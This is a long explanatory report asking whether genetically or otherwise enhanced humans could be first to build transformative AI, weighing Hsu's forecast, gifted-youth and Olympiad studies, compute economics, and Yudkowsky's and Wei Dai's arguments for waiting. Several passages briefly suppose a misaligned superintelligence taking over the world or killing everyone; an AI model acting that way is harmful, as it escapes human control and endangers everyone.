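# Whether enhanced humans could be the first to build transformative AI, and whether it matters who builds it

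## The question and its terms

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cognitive enhancement, which some writers call intelligence amplification, is any deliberate intervention that raises a person's mental ability above what it would otherwise have been. A few scientists, investors and writers on AI risk have connected the two ideas. Some expect people with enhanced minds to make the breakthroughs that lead to transformative AI. Others think such people should make them, because today's researchers may not be clever enough to do it safely.

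A couple with five embryos at a fertility clinic could buy, besides the usual screening for disease, a polygenic score for intelligence, a prediction that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. They could then implant the embryo that scores highest. The American startup Nucleus Genomics charges about $6,000 for such a service, according to ABP Live's *Can IVF Screening Predict A Child's IQ Before Birth?*, and The Daily Beast reports that some Silicon Valley parents pay as much as $50,000. Suppose the child is born in 2027, takes to mathematics, and at thirty-five runs the laboratory that trains the first transformative AI system. How likely is that? And if it happened, would the system differ from the one that a rival born without embryo selection would have built a year later?

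Some parents already have roughly this story in mind. According to The Daily Beast, Stephen Hsu, a physicist who co-founded an early embryo-screening company, told the Wall Street Journal that some customers want to create smarter humans and think "the smarter humans are the ones that make AI safe". *The “Smarter” Babies of Silicon Valley*, on the psychologist Howard Gardner's website, suggests that such parents may talk of saving the world partly to vindicate themselves. Nobody can yet test the parents' hope against adults who were selected for intelligence as embryos. Nucleus, for example, began scoring embryos only in 2025, so its first customers' children are infants at most.

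### Transformative AI and alignment

The standard definition comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In the short version, AI counts as transformative if it sets off a change at least as great as the one that farming brought, or the one that industry brought. A longer version offers three ways to qualify:

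- AI could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of the world's wages.
- The AI-based technology could itself drive the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

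Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be a looser term than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, or "superintelligence", which greatly exceeds humans in virtually every domain. A system that beat people only at designing experiments could be transformative without being either.

This definition is loose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to. This makes it hard to say who builds transformative AI first, partly because people may recognise the decisive technology only years later, when its origins may be spread across many laboratories. "Builders" here means the researchers and leaders whose work and decisions first produce transformative AI, but there may never be a definitive list of them.

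Writers on enhancement mostly use the term AGI, and some mean something narrower than transformative AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute working on how to keep AI from destroying humankind, has made the most detailed case for enhancement as an answer to AI risk. In his *FAQ* on whether AGI will come too soon for genetic enhancement to help, he uses the term only for systems that could improve themselves and would probably take over the world soon after being created. AI could upend the economy well before such systems exist. So someone could consistently think that enhanced researchers will arrive too late for transformative AI but in good time for AGI in Benson-Tilsen's sense. Some apparent disagreements about timing may come from this difference in definitions.

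Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or humanity intend. Those intentions can differ. A system that faithfully carried out the wishes of one ambitious founder would count as aligned with its developer, but everyone else might regret it. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* sets the stricter target, that the universe should "end up great for humans". Greater technical skill might help with either target, but only the stricter one also depends on whose wishes the system serves.

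### Kinds of enhancement

Embryo selection, the method in the example, doesn't alter DNA. Parents choose among embryos they already have. "Raising ability" is a slightly odd description of this, since selection changes which child is born rather than making anyone cleverer. Benson-Tilsen deals with this in *HIA and X-risk part 2* by counting as human intelligence amplification (HIA) any method that produces future people whose intelligence is higher "in expectation" than it would have been by default. The qualifier "in expectation" is needed because a high-scoring embryo can still become an unremarkable adult.

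Gene editing alters DNA. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia used it to treat an infant with a liver disorder, changing two of the six billion base pairs in the genome (Mother Jones, 2026). Editing an embryo for a complex trait would require changes at dozens to thousands of places, and the child would pass them on to their own children. Australia, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States prohibit editing embryos for reproduction.

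More ambitious schemes combine the two. Iterated embryo selection would repeat selection over several generations of cells in the laboratory before any child is born. In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), Beren Millidge sketches a similar process on an industrial scale, which would start with a very large population of embryos, narrow it down by editing, recombination and sequencing, and bring the survivors to term in artificial wombs. Nobody has done anything like this with humans.

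Other methods act on people who are already alive. Drugs change the brain's chemistry. Brain stimulation sends weak currents or magnetic pulses through the skull, and brain implants place electrodes inside it to connect neurons with a computer. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* adds gene editing in adult brain cells and stem cell transplants. The appeal of these methods is speed, because an embryo needs fifteen or twenty years to become a researcher. But Benson-Tilsen sees no adult method with a clear path to large gains, whereas the embryo route can draw on natural data from billions of living people about which genes go with intelligence. He is arguing for the embryo route, so his comparison may be biased, but the trade-off between speed and size of gain is hard to dispute.

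In this report, an enhanced researcher is one whose own ability was raised by biological means or by a brain implant. Using AI tools does not count, because if it did, nearly everyone in the field would already qualify and the question would be trivial.

### What an IQ score means

Claims about enhancement usually come in IQ points. Test makers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15. Because they fit scores to a bell curve, each score corresponds to a rarity. Russell Warne, a psychologist and chief scientist at a company that sells an IQ test, gives these conversions:

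| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People at or above this score |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | about 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | about 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | about 1 in 741 |
| 160 | 4 | about 1 in 31,574 |

The figure for 145 matches the Davidson Institute's *IQ and Educational Needs* (2024), which puts 13 people in 10,000 above that score. In a country of 340 million, the curve implies about 460,000 people above 145 and fewer than 11,000 above 160.

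Modest average gains excite people because the tail of the distribution is steep. Suppose some method raised a group's average by one standard deviation, to 115, without changing its spread. A score of 145 would then be two standard deviations above the group's average instead of three, and one member in 44 would reach it. Among 100,000 such children, about 2,300 would score above 145, compared with 135 without the method. About 135 would score above 160, compared with three. Still, 2,300 people would be a small addition to the 460,000 the country already has. The fifteen-point gain is also hypothetical. A 2019 study put the average gain from choosing among five embryos at 2.5 points, and Nucleus puts it at about 5, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026).

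IQ test makers work with finite samples, so they extrapolate scores at the extremes, and Warne says that scores above about 160 "cannot be normed meaningfully". When Hsu writes of an IQ over 1,000, he is counting standard deviations far past any score a test could give.

The central finding about mental tests, now more than a century old, is that people who do well on one kind tend to do well on all the others. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, report that a single general factor accounts for about 40 per cent of the differences in performance across a varied set of tests. It is stable, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7 between scores at age 11 and at about 80 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). It predicts school examination results strongly and job performance moderately, though somewhat better in complex jobs. Nobody knows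 what causes the general factor, and Deary and colleagues warn that it is "far from being all that matters".

Two of the gaps, in judgement and originality, bear directly on who should build AI. *Critical Thinking* (Halpern and Dunn, 2021) describes experiments in which people of high cognitive ability were as likely as anyone else to endorse positions that suited their biases and to prefer one-sided arguments to balanced ones. *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* (Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues, 2021) pooled 117 correlations from 30 studies and found an average of only 0.16, which corresponds to less than 3 per cent of the differences in creative achievement. The link was stronger in science than in the arts. However, the studies mostly covered hobbyists and working professionals and left out the rare people who redirect a field. The result therefore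 gives reason for doubt about the ordinary case but provides very little evidence about someone like Alan Turing.

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen includes wisdom and good judgement in the intelligence to be enhanced, but excludes character traits such as kindness, conscientiousness and determination. He concedes that in practice "intelligence" will mean IQ, because a trait that is hard to measure is hard to increase.

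### Five links

For the child in the example to matter in the way the parents hope, five things have to be true:

1. Enhancement raises ability substantially.
2. Enhanced people mature before transformative AI exists.
3. They enter AI research and come to lead it.
4. Their enhancement changes how they act as builders.
5. Differences among builders change the outcome.

Each link can fail while the others hold. The child might be brilliant but become a cellist, or might run the laboratory exactly as an ordinary director would have. The fifth link, the easiest to overlook, fails if replaceability is high, meaning that someone else would have made the same advance at about the same time. It matters most if transformative AI leads to value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that later generations cannot change it.

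A chain like this is weaker than it seems. If each of the five links had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have a chance of about 17 per cent. Those numbers are only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. The embryo selection now on sale is expected to add a few points, while Benson-Tilsen's "strong" amplification means 30 or 50, and the methods that might deliver it are still under development. Waiting for those methods would make the first link more likely to hold but the second less likely.

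### Forecast and proposal

People in this debate make two different claims and do not always separate them. The forecast is that enhanced people will build transformative AI. It depends only on the first three links, and someone could accept it while dreading the outcome. The proposal is that enhanced people should build it, or that humanity should wait until they can. It depends on the first, fourth and fifth links and treats the second as something to bring about, by slowing AI or speeding up enhancement. A person can support the proposal while thinking the forecast quite unlikely. Benson-Tilsen also loosens the third link in his *FAQ*, where he suggests that enhanced people might reduce the danger without building AI, for example by working out how to maintain a stronger ban on AGI.

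Hsu makes the forecast in Nautilus' *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*. Benson-Tilsen is the main advocate of the proposal, and Chase Denecke and Ben Korpan, who founded the now defunct company Bootstrap Bio, made a similar case in a 2023 essay, as Mother Jones reports. Among its opponents, Millidge thinks that keeping a population of radically enhanced humans aligned looks harder than aligning AI, and the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have long warned that cognitive enhancement without moral improvement could make catastrophe more likely. The objection that AI will arrive first is so common that Benson-Tilsen wrote his *FAQ* to answer it. He concedes there that enhancement through embryos is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within 15 years. The view that it hardly matters who makes the advance has roots in the sociology of science, especially Robert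 Merton's work on discoveries that several people made independently. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. In 2017 he wrote that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces were all going to happen, and he has since invested in an embryo-editing startup.

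## The forecast that enhanced people will lead AI research

Stephen Hsu made the fullest version of this forecast in 2015, when he was a professor of theoretical physics and an adviser to the genomics company BGI. Neural networks had recently overtaken people at a few narrow tasks, such as recognising images, and the language models behind chatbots were still years away. In Nautilus, Hsu considered whether AI or genetic modification would have the greater impact by 2050. He argued that the two would develop together, because genetic modification would make the people designing the machines smarter.

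### Hsu's argument

His reasoning comes down to five claims:

1. Intelligence is much harder to build than it looks. Finding it means searching an effectively infinite space of possible programs, and evolution needed billions of years and trillions of organisms to do that.
2. A handful of people with very unusual minds, above all Alan Turing and John von Neumann, led the computer revolution.
3. AI research already pushes even very bright people to their limits, and steady progress will need deeper comprehension than they have.
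4. Genetics will eventually produce people well beyond any historical figure in ability (Hsu put the theoretical ceiling at about 100 standard deviations above average). By 2050 the process will probably have begun.
5. Better minds will invent better machine learning, which will speed up the improvement of human DNA, which will produce better minds still.

Hsu concluded that enhanced humans would drive change for the next hundred years, though machines might eventually surpass them. He expected everyone else to lose touch with the most important developments and come to treat AI as "everyday technological magic". He was fairly cheerful about this future, but he was only forecasting it, not proposing it.

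The forecast depends heavily on AI progress being slow. If ordinary researchers can build transformative AI while the first enhanced children are still at school, the forecast will fail even if all the other claims are true. AI experts in one poll expected human-level machines around 2050, but Hsu thought they were overconfident. He compared them to islanders who find wartime aircraft parts on the beach and think they can make their own.

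His dates are not quite consistent. He expected the editing of embryos for intelligence to have begun by 2050, but he also expected the people who design machines in 2050 to be smarter than those of 2015. Children edited shortly before 2050 would be too young to work by then. For enhanced researchers to be at work in 2050, parents would have had to start enhancing embryos in the 2020s. Some did, but only through embryo selection, which offers modest gains.

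A few of his nearer forecasts can already be checked. He expected that within about a decade, with data from roughly a million human genomes, algorithms for predicting traits from DNA would suddenly become much more effective. His companion essay in Nautilus, *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, said parents could then raise their child's IQ by 15 or more points by choosing among ten or so embryos. Companies do now sell such predictions, as he expected, but the gains are smaller. Nucleus's figure is about 5 points for a choice among five embryos, and choosing among ten with the same predictor would raise that by only about a third. The genetic half of the feedback loop is therefore developing much more slowly than he forecast, while the AI half is developing faster.

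### Progress without deeper comprehension

Hsu's claim about comprehension has had the clearest test. In 2015 he called work on neural networks "largely an empirical black art" and quoted the physicist Michael Nielsen's view that fully understanding them "tests the limits of the human mind". Hsu thought a researcher might get lucky with a particular design, but he found it "hard to imagine systematic improvements without deeper comprehension".

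Systematic improvements came anyway. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and found that their errors in predicting text fell smoothly as the computing power used in training grew. The curve was a power law, with the error measure proportional to C raised to the power −0.05, where C is the amount of computing. Ten times the computing therefore cut the error measure by about 11 per cent. A laboratory could measure the curve on small models and predict roughly how well a much larger one would do. In the same year OpenAI published GPT-3, which had almost the same design as its predecessor, GPT-2, but more than a hundred times as many adjustable numbers.

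Nobody had a settled explanation for the curve's shape, and the finished networks remained poorly understood. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025 that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own systems work. Researchers with no genetic enhancement built systems of this kind, which now write software and prove new theorems.

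Hsu may well have been right that people could not find an intelligent program by thinking hard about the possibilities, but he seems to have misjudged how the search would be done. Researchers choose a network and a training method, which automatically adjusts billions of numbers to improve the network's outputs. This is closer to evolution's brute force than to Turing's insight, and computing power has proved far easier to increase than human intelligence.

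Hsu does have a partial defence. Kaplan's curve is a kind of understanding, though a shallow one, and Kaplan is a theoretical physicist by training, like Hsu. Someone also had to think of the network designs that made large-scale training worthwhile. And brute force could stop working before AI becomes transformative, which would leave the sort of problem Hsu had in mind and restore much of his argument's force, but there is little sign of that so far.

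### Turing and von Neumann

Hsu's historical case rests mainly on Turing and von Neumann. Turing described an imaginary machine that could carry out any computation by following stored instructions, and von Neumann helped turn the idea into designs for early electronic computers such as the EDVAC. Both also did important work elsewhere, Turing in breaking German codes and von Neumann in quantum theory and the American atomic bomb project. The Nobel-winning physicist Hans Bethe said von Neumann's brain seemed to belong to "another species, an evolution beyond man".

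Von Neumann and Turing were clearly extraordinary, but two examples are limited evidence. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, point out that a study which starts from famous scientists and looks backwards has selected people by their success, so it can't easily identify the causes. Hsu leaves out people of similar ability whose work led nowhere, and says little about the two men's colleagues. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly led the engineering of the EDVAC and resented the credit that von Neumann received for it. Alonzo Church reached Turing's central result in the same year by a different route.

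The hardware side of the computer revolution fits Hsu's picture less well. In 1921 the psychologist Lewis Terman began recruiting children with high IQs for a long study of genius. *How to raise a genius* (Clynes, 2016) reports that he turned down William Shockley, who scored 129 and later shared a Nobel Prize for inventing the transistor, and Luis Alvarez, who also went on to win a Nobel Prize in physics. Only a few of the children he accepted became esteemed scientists. Shockley's rejection is a reason to doubt that a test can pick out the particular people who will transform a field, but not a reason to doubt that ability matters, since a score of 129 is still in roughly the top 3 per cent.

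More fundamentally, Hsu assumes that achievement rises much faster than ability. In Nautilus, he approves of a scale that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau used to rank theorists, on which a score lower by one meant ten times the impact. Landau gave Niels Bohr and Paul Dirac a 1 and Einstein a 0.5, which made Einstein's impact about three times theirs. Landau was ranking achievements, so his scale doesn't show how achievement depends on ability. But if achievement does rise that steeply with ability, moving a few people a little further into the tail of ability could matter more than moving thousands of people up from the average.

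### Ability and later achievement

Better evidence comes from studies that measured people first and then followed them over time. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University, is the longest-running survey of gifted children still under way. In 1972 he gave 450 bright children aged 12 to 14 the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admissions test meant for 16- to 18-year-olds. They would all have scored near the top of an ordinary school test, which would have hidden the differences between them. The study has since tracked about 5,000 people.

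*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) bears directly on the forecast. The study took 1,586 people who had scored in the top 1 per cent by age 13 and looked for their patents and scientific publications more than 25 years later. Among people with the same level of highest degree, whether a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, the share with at least one patent or publication rose with the early score.

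This is evidence against the popular idea that IQ stops mattering above about 120. In *Intellectual Precocity* (2021), Lubinski and Benbow, who have run the study for decades, reject any such threshold. They divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 per cent, into four groups by score, and found that the top group was the most likely to have earned doctorates, published research, taken out patents and reached high incomes. Wai and Brown, reviewing a wider literature, also find little consistent support for a threshold. So if enhancement did move people from very bright to exceptional, there is some reason to expect them to produce more scientific work.

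The size of the difference is less certain. Hsu writes that the top fifth of the group were six times as likely as the bottom fifth to have a patent, 18 times as likely to have a doctorate in science or engineering, and almost eight times as likely to have tenure in those fields at a leading research university. He cites no paper for these ratios, and the published analysis uses quarters rather than fifths. The percentages behind a large ratio can also be small. Lubinski and Benbow report on two groups, totalling 579 people, whose scores by age 13 put them in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning, with estimated IQs mostly above 160. Between 9 and 15 per cent held a patent, compared with about 1 per cent of the general population, and between 37 and 44 per cent had doctorates. Only 4.3 per cent of one group and 7.5 per cent of the other had tenure at a research-intensive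 university.

At those rates, a thousand enhanced children of this calibre would produce between 43 and 75 such professors, spread across all disciplines. More of them might choose AI than earlier generations did, because the field is now larger and much better paid. Joseph Bates, the 12-year-old whose boredom first drew Stanley's attention in 1968, did become a pioneer in artificial intelligence, and Sergey Brin, who went through the related talent programme, co-founded Google. Still, most people of very high ability work in other fields, and enhanced children might too.

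The kind of ability matters too. Researchers later tested spatial reasoning, the ability to picture and manipulate objects in the mind, in one group of 563 participants. By age 48, 160 of them had published research or obtained a patent. Mathematical and verbal scores accounted for 10.5 per cent of the variation in which of four areas these people had succeeded in, and spatial scores for another 7.5 per cent. Lubinski and Benbow describe an analysis of what kind of work people did, so these percentages don't show who will make the larger discovery. Clynes, however, presents similar figures as if they measured how many patents and papers people produced.

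The study also helped the children it measured, because Stanley wanted to nurture their talent. Many skipped school years or took special courses. Grade-skippers were 60 per cent more likely to earn doctorates or patents than similarly able children who stayed with their age group. They may also have been more or less ambitious, but schooling probably had some effect. Readers of Hsu's blog post on Park and colleagues' results, *Horsepower matters; psychometrics works* (2009), asked whether the higher scorers had simply gone to better schools. Lubinski and Benbow answer part of this objection by showing that the pattern remains after they account for the quality of people's universities. Differences in schooling before the age of 13 are harder to rule out.

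Motivation also separates people of similar ability. In *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?*, McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow (2019) followed 714 students who in 1992 had just begun graduate work in leading American science and engineering departments. Twenty-five years later, those who had become leaders in their fields tended to focus more on work and put in longer hours than the rest. Selecting embryos for intelligence would not obviously increase that motivation.

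### The Olympiad contestants

Economists have found a similar pattern in mathematics, which is closer to AI research than most subjects. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced the later careers of all 4,710 teenagers who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Contestants attempt six problems worth a total of 42 points, and the average score was 16, with a standard deviation of 11.

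Each additional point went with:

- a rise of one percentage point in the chance of earning a mathematics doctorate, which 22 per cent of contestants did;
- 2.6 per cent more mathematical publications;
- 4.3 per cent more citations.

A contestant who scored one standard deviation higher could therefore expect nearly 30 per cent more publications. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones. The difference was greatest at the top. Olympiad gold medallists with mathematics doctorates were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as graduates of the ten leading doctoral programmes.

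That is probably the strongest single number in favour of Hsu's view that exceptional ability matters most for exceptional work. It is also a rough one, because only about nine of the 4,710 contestants won the medal. Scores leave most of the differences among contestants unexplained. In their appendix, Agarwal and Gaule show that a contestant's score, country and year together account for about 14 per cent of the variation in publications and almost none of the variation in who wins a Fields Medal. (Any predictor does badly by that measure when the outcome is so rare.)

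To test whether high scores helped people by impressing universities, Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants who just reached the threshold for a medal with those who just missed it. The better medal had no detectable effect on doctorates, publications or citations, although the estimates were imprecise. This makes it somewhat more likely that the scores reflected something real about the contestants.

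Contestants' home countries mattered about as much as their scores. Those from low-income countries produced 34 per cent fewer publications and received 56 per cent fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. Going by the study's estimates, making up for either gap would take about 12 extra points, slightly more than one standard deviation. Agarwal suggests in F&D's *The Economics of Talent* (2025) that contestants from poorer countries may lack access to top universities and global networks. He and Gaule calculate that if contestants from poorer countries had been as productive as those from rich ones, the whole group would have produced about 10 per cent more publications. Closing this gap could provide some additional first-rate mathematicians without waiting for a new generation to be born.

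Olympiad scores also reflect both ability and training, and Agarwal and Gaule take no position on how much each contributes. *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* describes a later experiment in which they recruited 620 highly gifted students from 44 countries and randomly assigned some of them to an 18-week course in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Among students who went on to the Olympiad, those from the course did better on the combinatorics problems. So we can't credit a high scorer's whole advantage to the kind of difference that genetic selection could produce.

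*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to conflict with both groups of studies. It reviews research on top scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players, and concludes that exceptional children and world-class adults are mostly different people. Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* reports that the review covered more than 34,000 top performers and that, in several examples, about 90 per cent of the two groups were different people. According to *Is talented youth nurtured the wrong way?*, from the lead author's university, RPTU, the very best adults had usually practised several disciplines when young and had improved more gradually than those just below them.

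The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because early performance in a sport or an instrument differs from reasoning ability. Both can also be true because gifted children are so rare that they can be far more likely than others to reach the top and still make up a small part of those who get there. The same applies to enhanced researchers. If 1,000 of them worked alongside 100,000 ordinary researchers, and each was twenty times as likely as an ordinary researcher to make a major breakthrough, they would make only one breakthrough in six. To make half of them, each would have to be a hundred times as likely.

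All these studies compare people whose abilities differ naturally. None tested the effect of raising someone's ability, and a person whose score rises by some new method might not gain everything that usually comes with a high score. The studies give decent support to a modest version of Hsu's claim, that more able people have a better chance of making important discoveries, but much less support to the idea that a field's breakthroughs cannot happen without a few such people.

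### Teams and computing power

Turing wrote his 1936 paper on computable numbers alone. Three people wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current boom in AI. Eight wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and 31 wrote the paper on GPT-3. In 2007 Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi reported a similar shift from lone authors to teams in almost every field, based on 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 over 45 years, and papers by teams were cited more often than papers by lone authors.

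Author counts are a crude measure. A team of thirty may depend on the ideas of two people, and a brilliant leader with thirty good colleagues may achieve more than a brilliant person alone. But when a project needs engineers, data specialists and people to keep thousands of processors running, one member's extra ability accounts for less of the result.

Computing power may limit AI progress more than researchers' ability does. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain why AI training had become so much more efficient between 2012 and 2023, about 22,000 times by an earlier estimate. Most of the gain that they could account for came from switching from an older network design to the transformer, whose advantage grew with the amount of computing. This supports both sides to some extent. One good idea was worth more than many small refinements, as Hsu would expect. But the idea produced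 such large gains only because companies could afford to train enormous models. Its inventors were also eight unenhanced employees and associates of Google.

Whether abler researchers could make up for a shortage of computing depends on how well one can replace the other. Economists often describe this with a formula. Let K be a laboratory's computing power for research and L its research labour, and suppose that the two count equally. The rate of progress Y is then

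Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), is high when either input can easily replace the other. If K and L both start at 1 and enhancement raises L to 100 while the computers stay the same, an elasticity of 2 makes progress about thirty times as fast. With an elasticity of one half, progress doesn't quite double, because the researchers have far more ideas than they can test.

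In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their simpler model implied that labour could readily replace computing. A second model, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, implied that the two were complements, so a shortage of either would hold progress back. Data from four companies isn't enough to show which model is right, and much of the forecast depends on the answer. The estimates also treat research labour as a quantity, but an exceptional researcher might be valuable mainly for knowing which experiments not to run, which would have much the same effect as having more computers.

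The companies seem to think that individuals matter. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta was presumably paying partly for knowledge of a rival's methods, or to deprive a rival of its staff, but a researcher's judgement could also be worth that much. A researcher whose judgement makes a billion dollars' worth of computing 10 per cent more productive has added $100 million of value. Such pay is therefore compatible with computing being the main driver of progress, and may even result from it, since the more a laboratory spends on computers, the more it gains from someone who uses them well.

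If laboratories need more research ability, they can also get it from AI systems, which already do a growing share of AI research. The better minds in Hsu's feedback loop may therefore be AI systems rather than enhanced people.

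## The proposal to wait for enhanced researchers

Hsu expected enhanced people to take over AI research in the ordinary course of events. People who propose waiting for them believe that a superintelligent machine with the wrong aims could kill everyone, and that today's researchers may well build one by mistake. The best known of these proponents, Eliezer Yudkowsky, at first opposed waiting.

### Yudkowsky's doubts in 2008

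Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Benson-Tilsen later worked. Early in his career he considered working on human enhancement but chose AI, mainly because he didn't expect enhancement to come soon enough to matter. He gave his reasons in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), arguing that it is easier to build a jumbo jet from scratch than to enlarge a living bird into one, because enlarging the bird requires the same understanding of flight and also has to work around the bird's anatomy. His main example of enhancement was an extreme one, scanning a person's brain into a computer and upgrading the copy. He thought that by the time anyone could do that, somebody would probably already have had the computing power and the brain science to build AI.

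The analogy fits embryo selection less well, because a predictor built from correlations between genes and test scores works even if nobody knows how brains produce intelligence. Breeders similarly produced faster horses without knowing how muscles work.

His point about the size of the gain is harder to answer. Raising an average person's IQ to 140 gives humanity no new ability, since the same money could go to finding and hiring someone who is already that smart. By this standard, enhancement changes the odds only if it produces people smarter than anyone now alive, and the few IQ points now on sale are not enough. Yudkowsky also feared that people enhanced that much might not stay sane.

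He would still have been "pleasantly surprised" if augmented humans had built a safe AI first, and refused only to stop his own work and wait for them. He argued that waiting would do no harm if AI was much harder than enhancement, but could be fatal if it was easier. He also saw little prospect of holding everyone else back. He wrote that a determined group can speed up a technology it likes, but halting a dangerous one tends to require everybody's agreement.

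The chapter's closing pages nevertheless contain the idea behind the later proposal. Yudkowsky imagines future historians describing the present as an adolescence, when people were clever enough to create tremendous problems for themselves but not quite clever enough to solve them.

### Two thresholds

Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose design for digital money anticipated Bitcoin, drew the opposite practical conclusion in *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011). He assumed that humanity would eventually want a superintelligence that shared its values, because a world without smarter-than-human minds seemed unlikely to last. The open question was whether to enhance its builders first.

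Dai reasoned that there must be a minimum intelligence below which people have practically no chance of building a safe superintelligence, and another minimum for building an unsafe one. Humans seemed "at best just barely smart enough" to build an unsafe one. The minimum for a safe system can't be lower, because safety is an extra requirement, and it would be surprising if the two minimums were the same. If the minimum for a safe system is higher, today's researchers may be able to build an unsafe superintelligence but not a safe one. In an extreme case, if a safe system needed at least ten people with IQs of 200, there would be little point in starting now.

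Dai therefore suggested producing more people as capable as von Neumann, by cloning or embryo selection, and trying to delay all significant AI work until they grew up. If the effort went wrong, the future would at least be more likely to keep some human values. The post describes these as known ways to get many more geniuses. That was optimistic, since embryo selection is still far too weak for that and nobody is known to have cloned a human.

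Some of the best objections are in the comments on the post. One reader pointed out that people build things with knowledge as well as intelligence, and that knowledge accumulates. Humans invented both windmills and space shuttles, presumably without becoming much more intelligent in between. Dai replied that the argument assumed a time limit of about a century, and that a people who could develop windmills by trial and error might be unable to develop the mathematics needed for a shuttle. The reader thought they would eventually succeed if they developed scientific institutions and their civilisation survived.

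On that account, Dai's thresholds are partly claims about speed. Ordinary researchers might need two hundred years to do what enhanced ones could do in thirty, and a long enough pause would then be a substitute for enhancement. Dai's argument is strongest if alignment depends on ideas that ordinary people could never reach, and nobody knows whether it does.

Dai also argued that safe AI is at least as hard to build as unsafe AI, so a race between them favours unsafe AI. The difficulty of making people smarter isn't tied to the difficulty of AI in this way, so enhancement could come first. This is true, but the enhanced researchers would still have to solve the harder problem while everyone else worked on the easier one, which is presumably why Dai wanted to delay AI as well.

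### The inverted U

Dai also considered the danger that people trying to build a safe AI would accidentally build an unsafe one, or help somebody else to. Plotted against the builders' intelligence, this risk "seems safe to assume" to have the shape of an upside-down U, low at both ends and high in the middle. The post doesn't derive the curve, but a simple formula produces it. Let B be the chance that a group manages to build a superintelligence at all, and H the chance that the result is harmful if they do. The risk of an accident is then

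R = B × H

As ability rises, B goes up and H goes down. If B rises first and H falls later, R climbs and then drops. These figures are invented to show the pattern:

| Builders | B: they succeed in building it | H: it is harmful if built | R: risk of accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 95% | 19% |
| Slightly enhanced | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Greatly enhanced | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Beyond any historical genius | 98% | 5% | 5% |

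In the second row, a little extra ability makes the builders two and a half times as likely to succeed but barely any safer, so the risk more than doubles. The third row shows that getting past the peak in risk is not enough. Those builders are much safer than the slightly enhanced ones but still riskier than the ordinary ones, who mostly fail.

The curve rises on the assumption that lack of ability is what holds builders back, and that their failures do no damage. It falls on the assumption that ability eventually brings safety, because very able people either solve alignment or recognise that they haven't and stop. The assumption behind the fall is more doubtful. A reader asked Dai for evidence that researchers of von Neumann's intelligence would be even twice as likely to get a safe result. Dai answered that if such people couldn't attempt it safely, they would probably realise this and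 find a more indirect route. This may be true, but it is a guess about their judgement.

The curve also doesn't show where humanity now stands on it. In 2011 it was reasonable to place ordinary researchers near the bottom of the rising side. They have since gone much further than Dai seems to have expected, and if they can build a superintelligence without enhancement, B is already close to 100 per cent. In that case they are past the rising side, and any enhancement that lowers H lowers the risk. That would remove the best reason to fear small enhancements, but only because the overall situation has become more dangerous. This argument also ignores timing, since slightly abler researchers might build the machine some years sooner even if it would have been built anyway.

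Leaks complicate the idea that risk falls as researchers get cleverer, because a cleverer group has better ideas to leak, and Dai counted help to other people's unsafe projects as part of the risk. Dai doubted that safety researchers could keep secrets for long and wondered whether they should stick to subjects such as metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, which would be little use to anyone building an unsafe machine.

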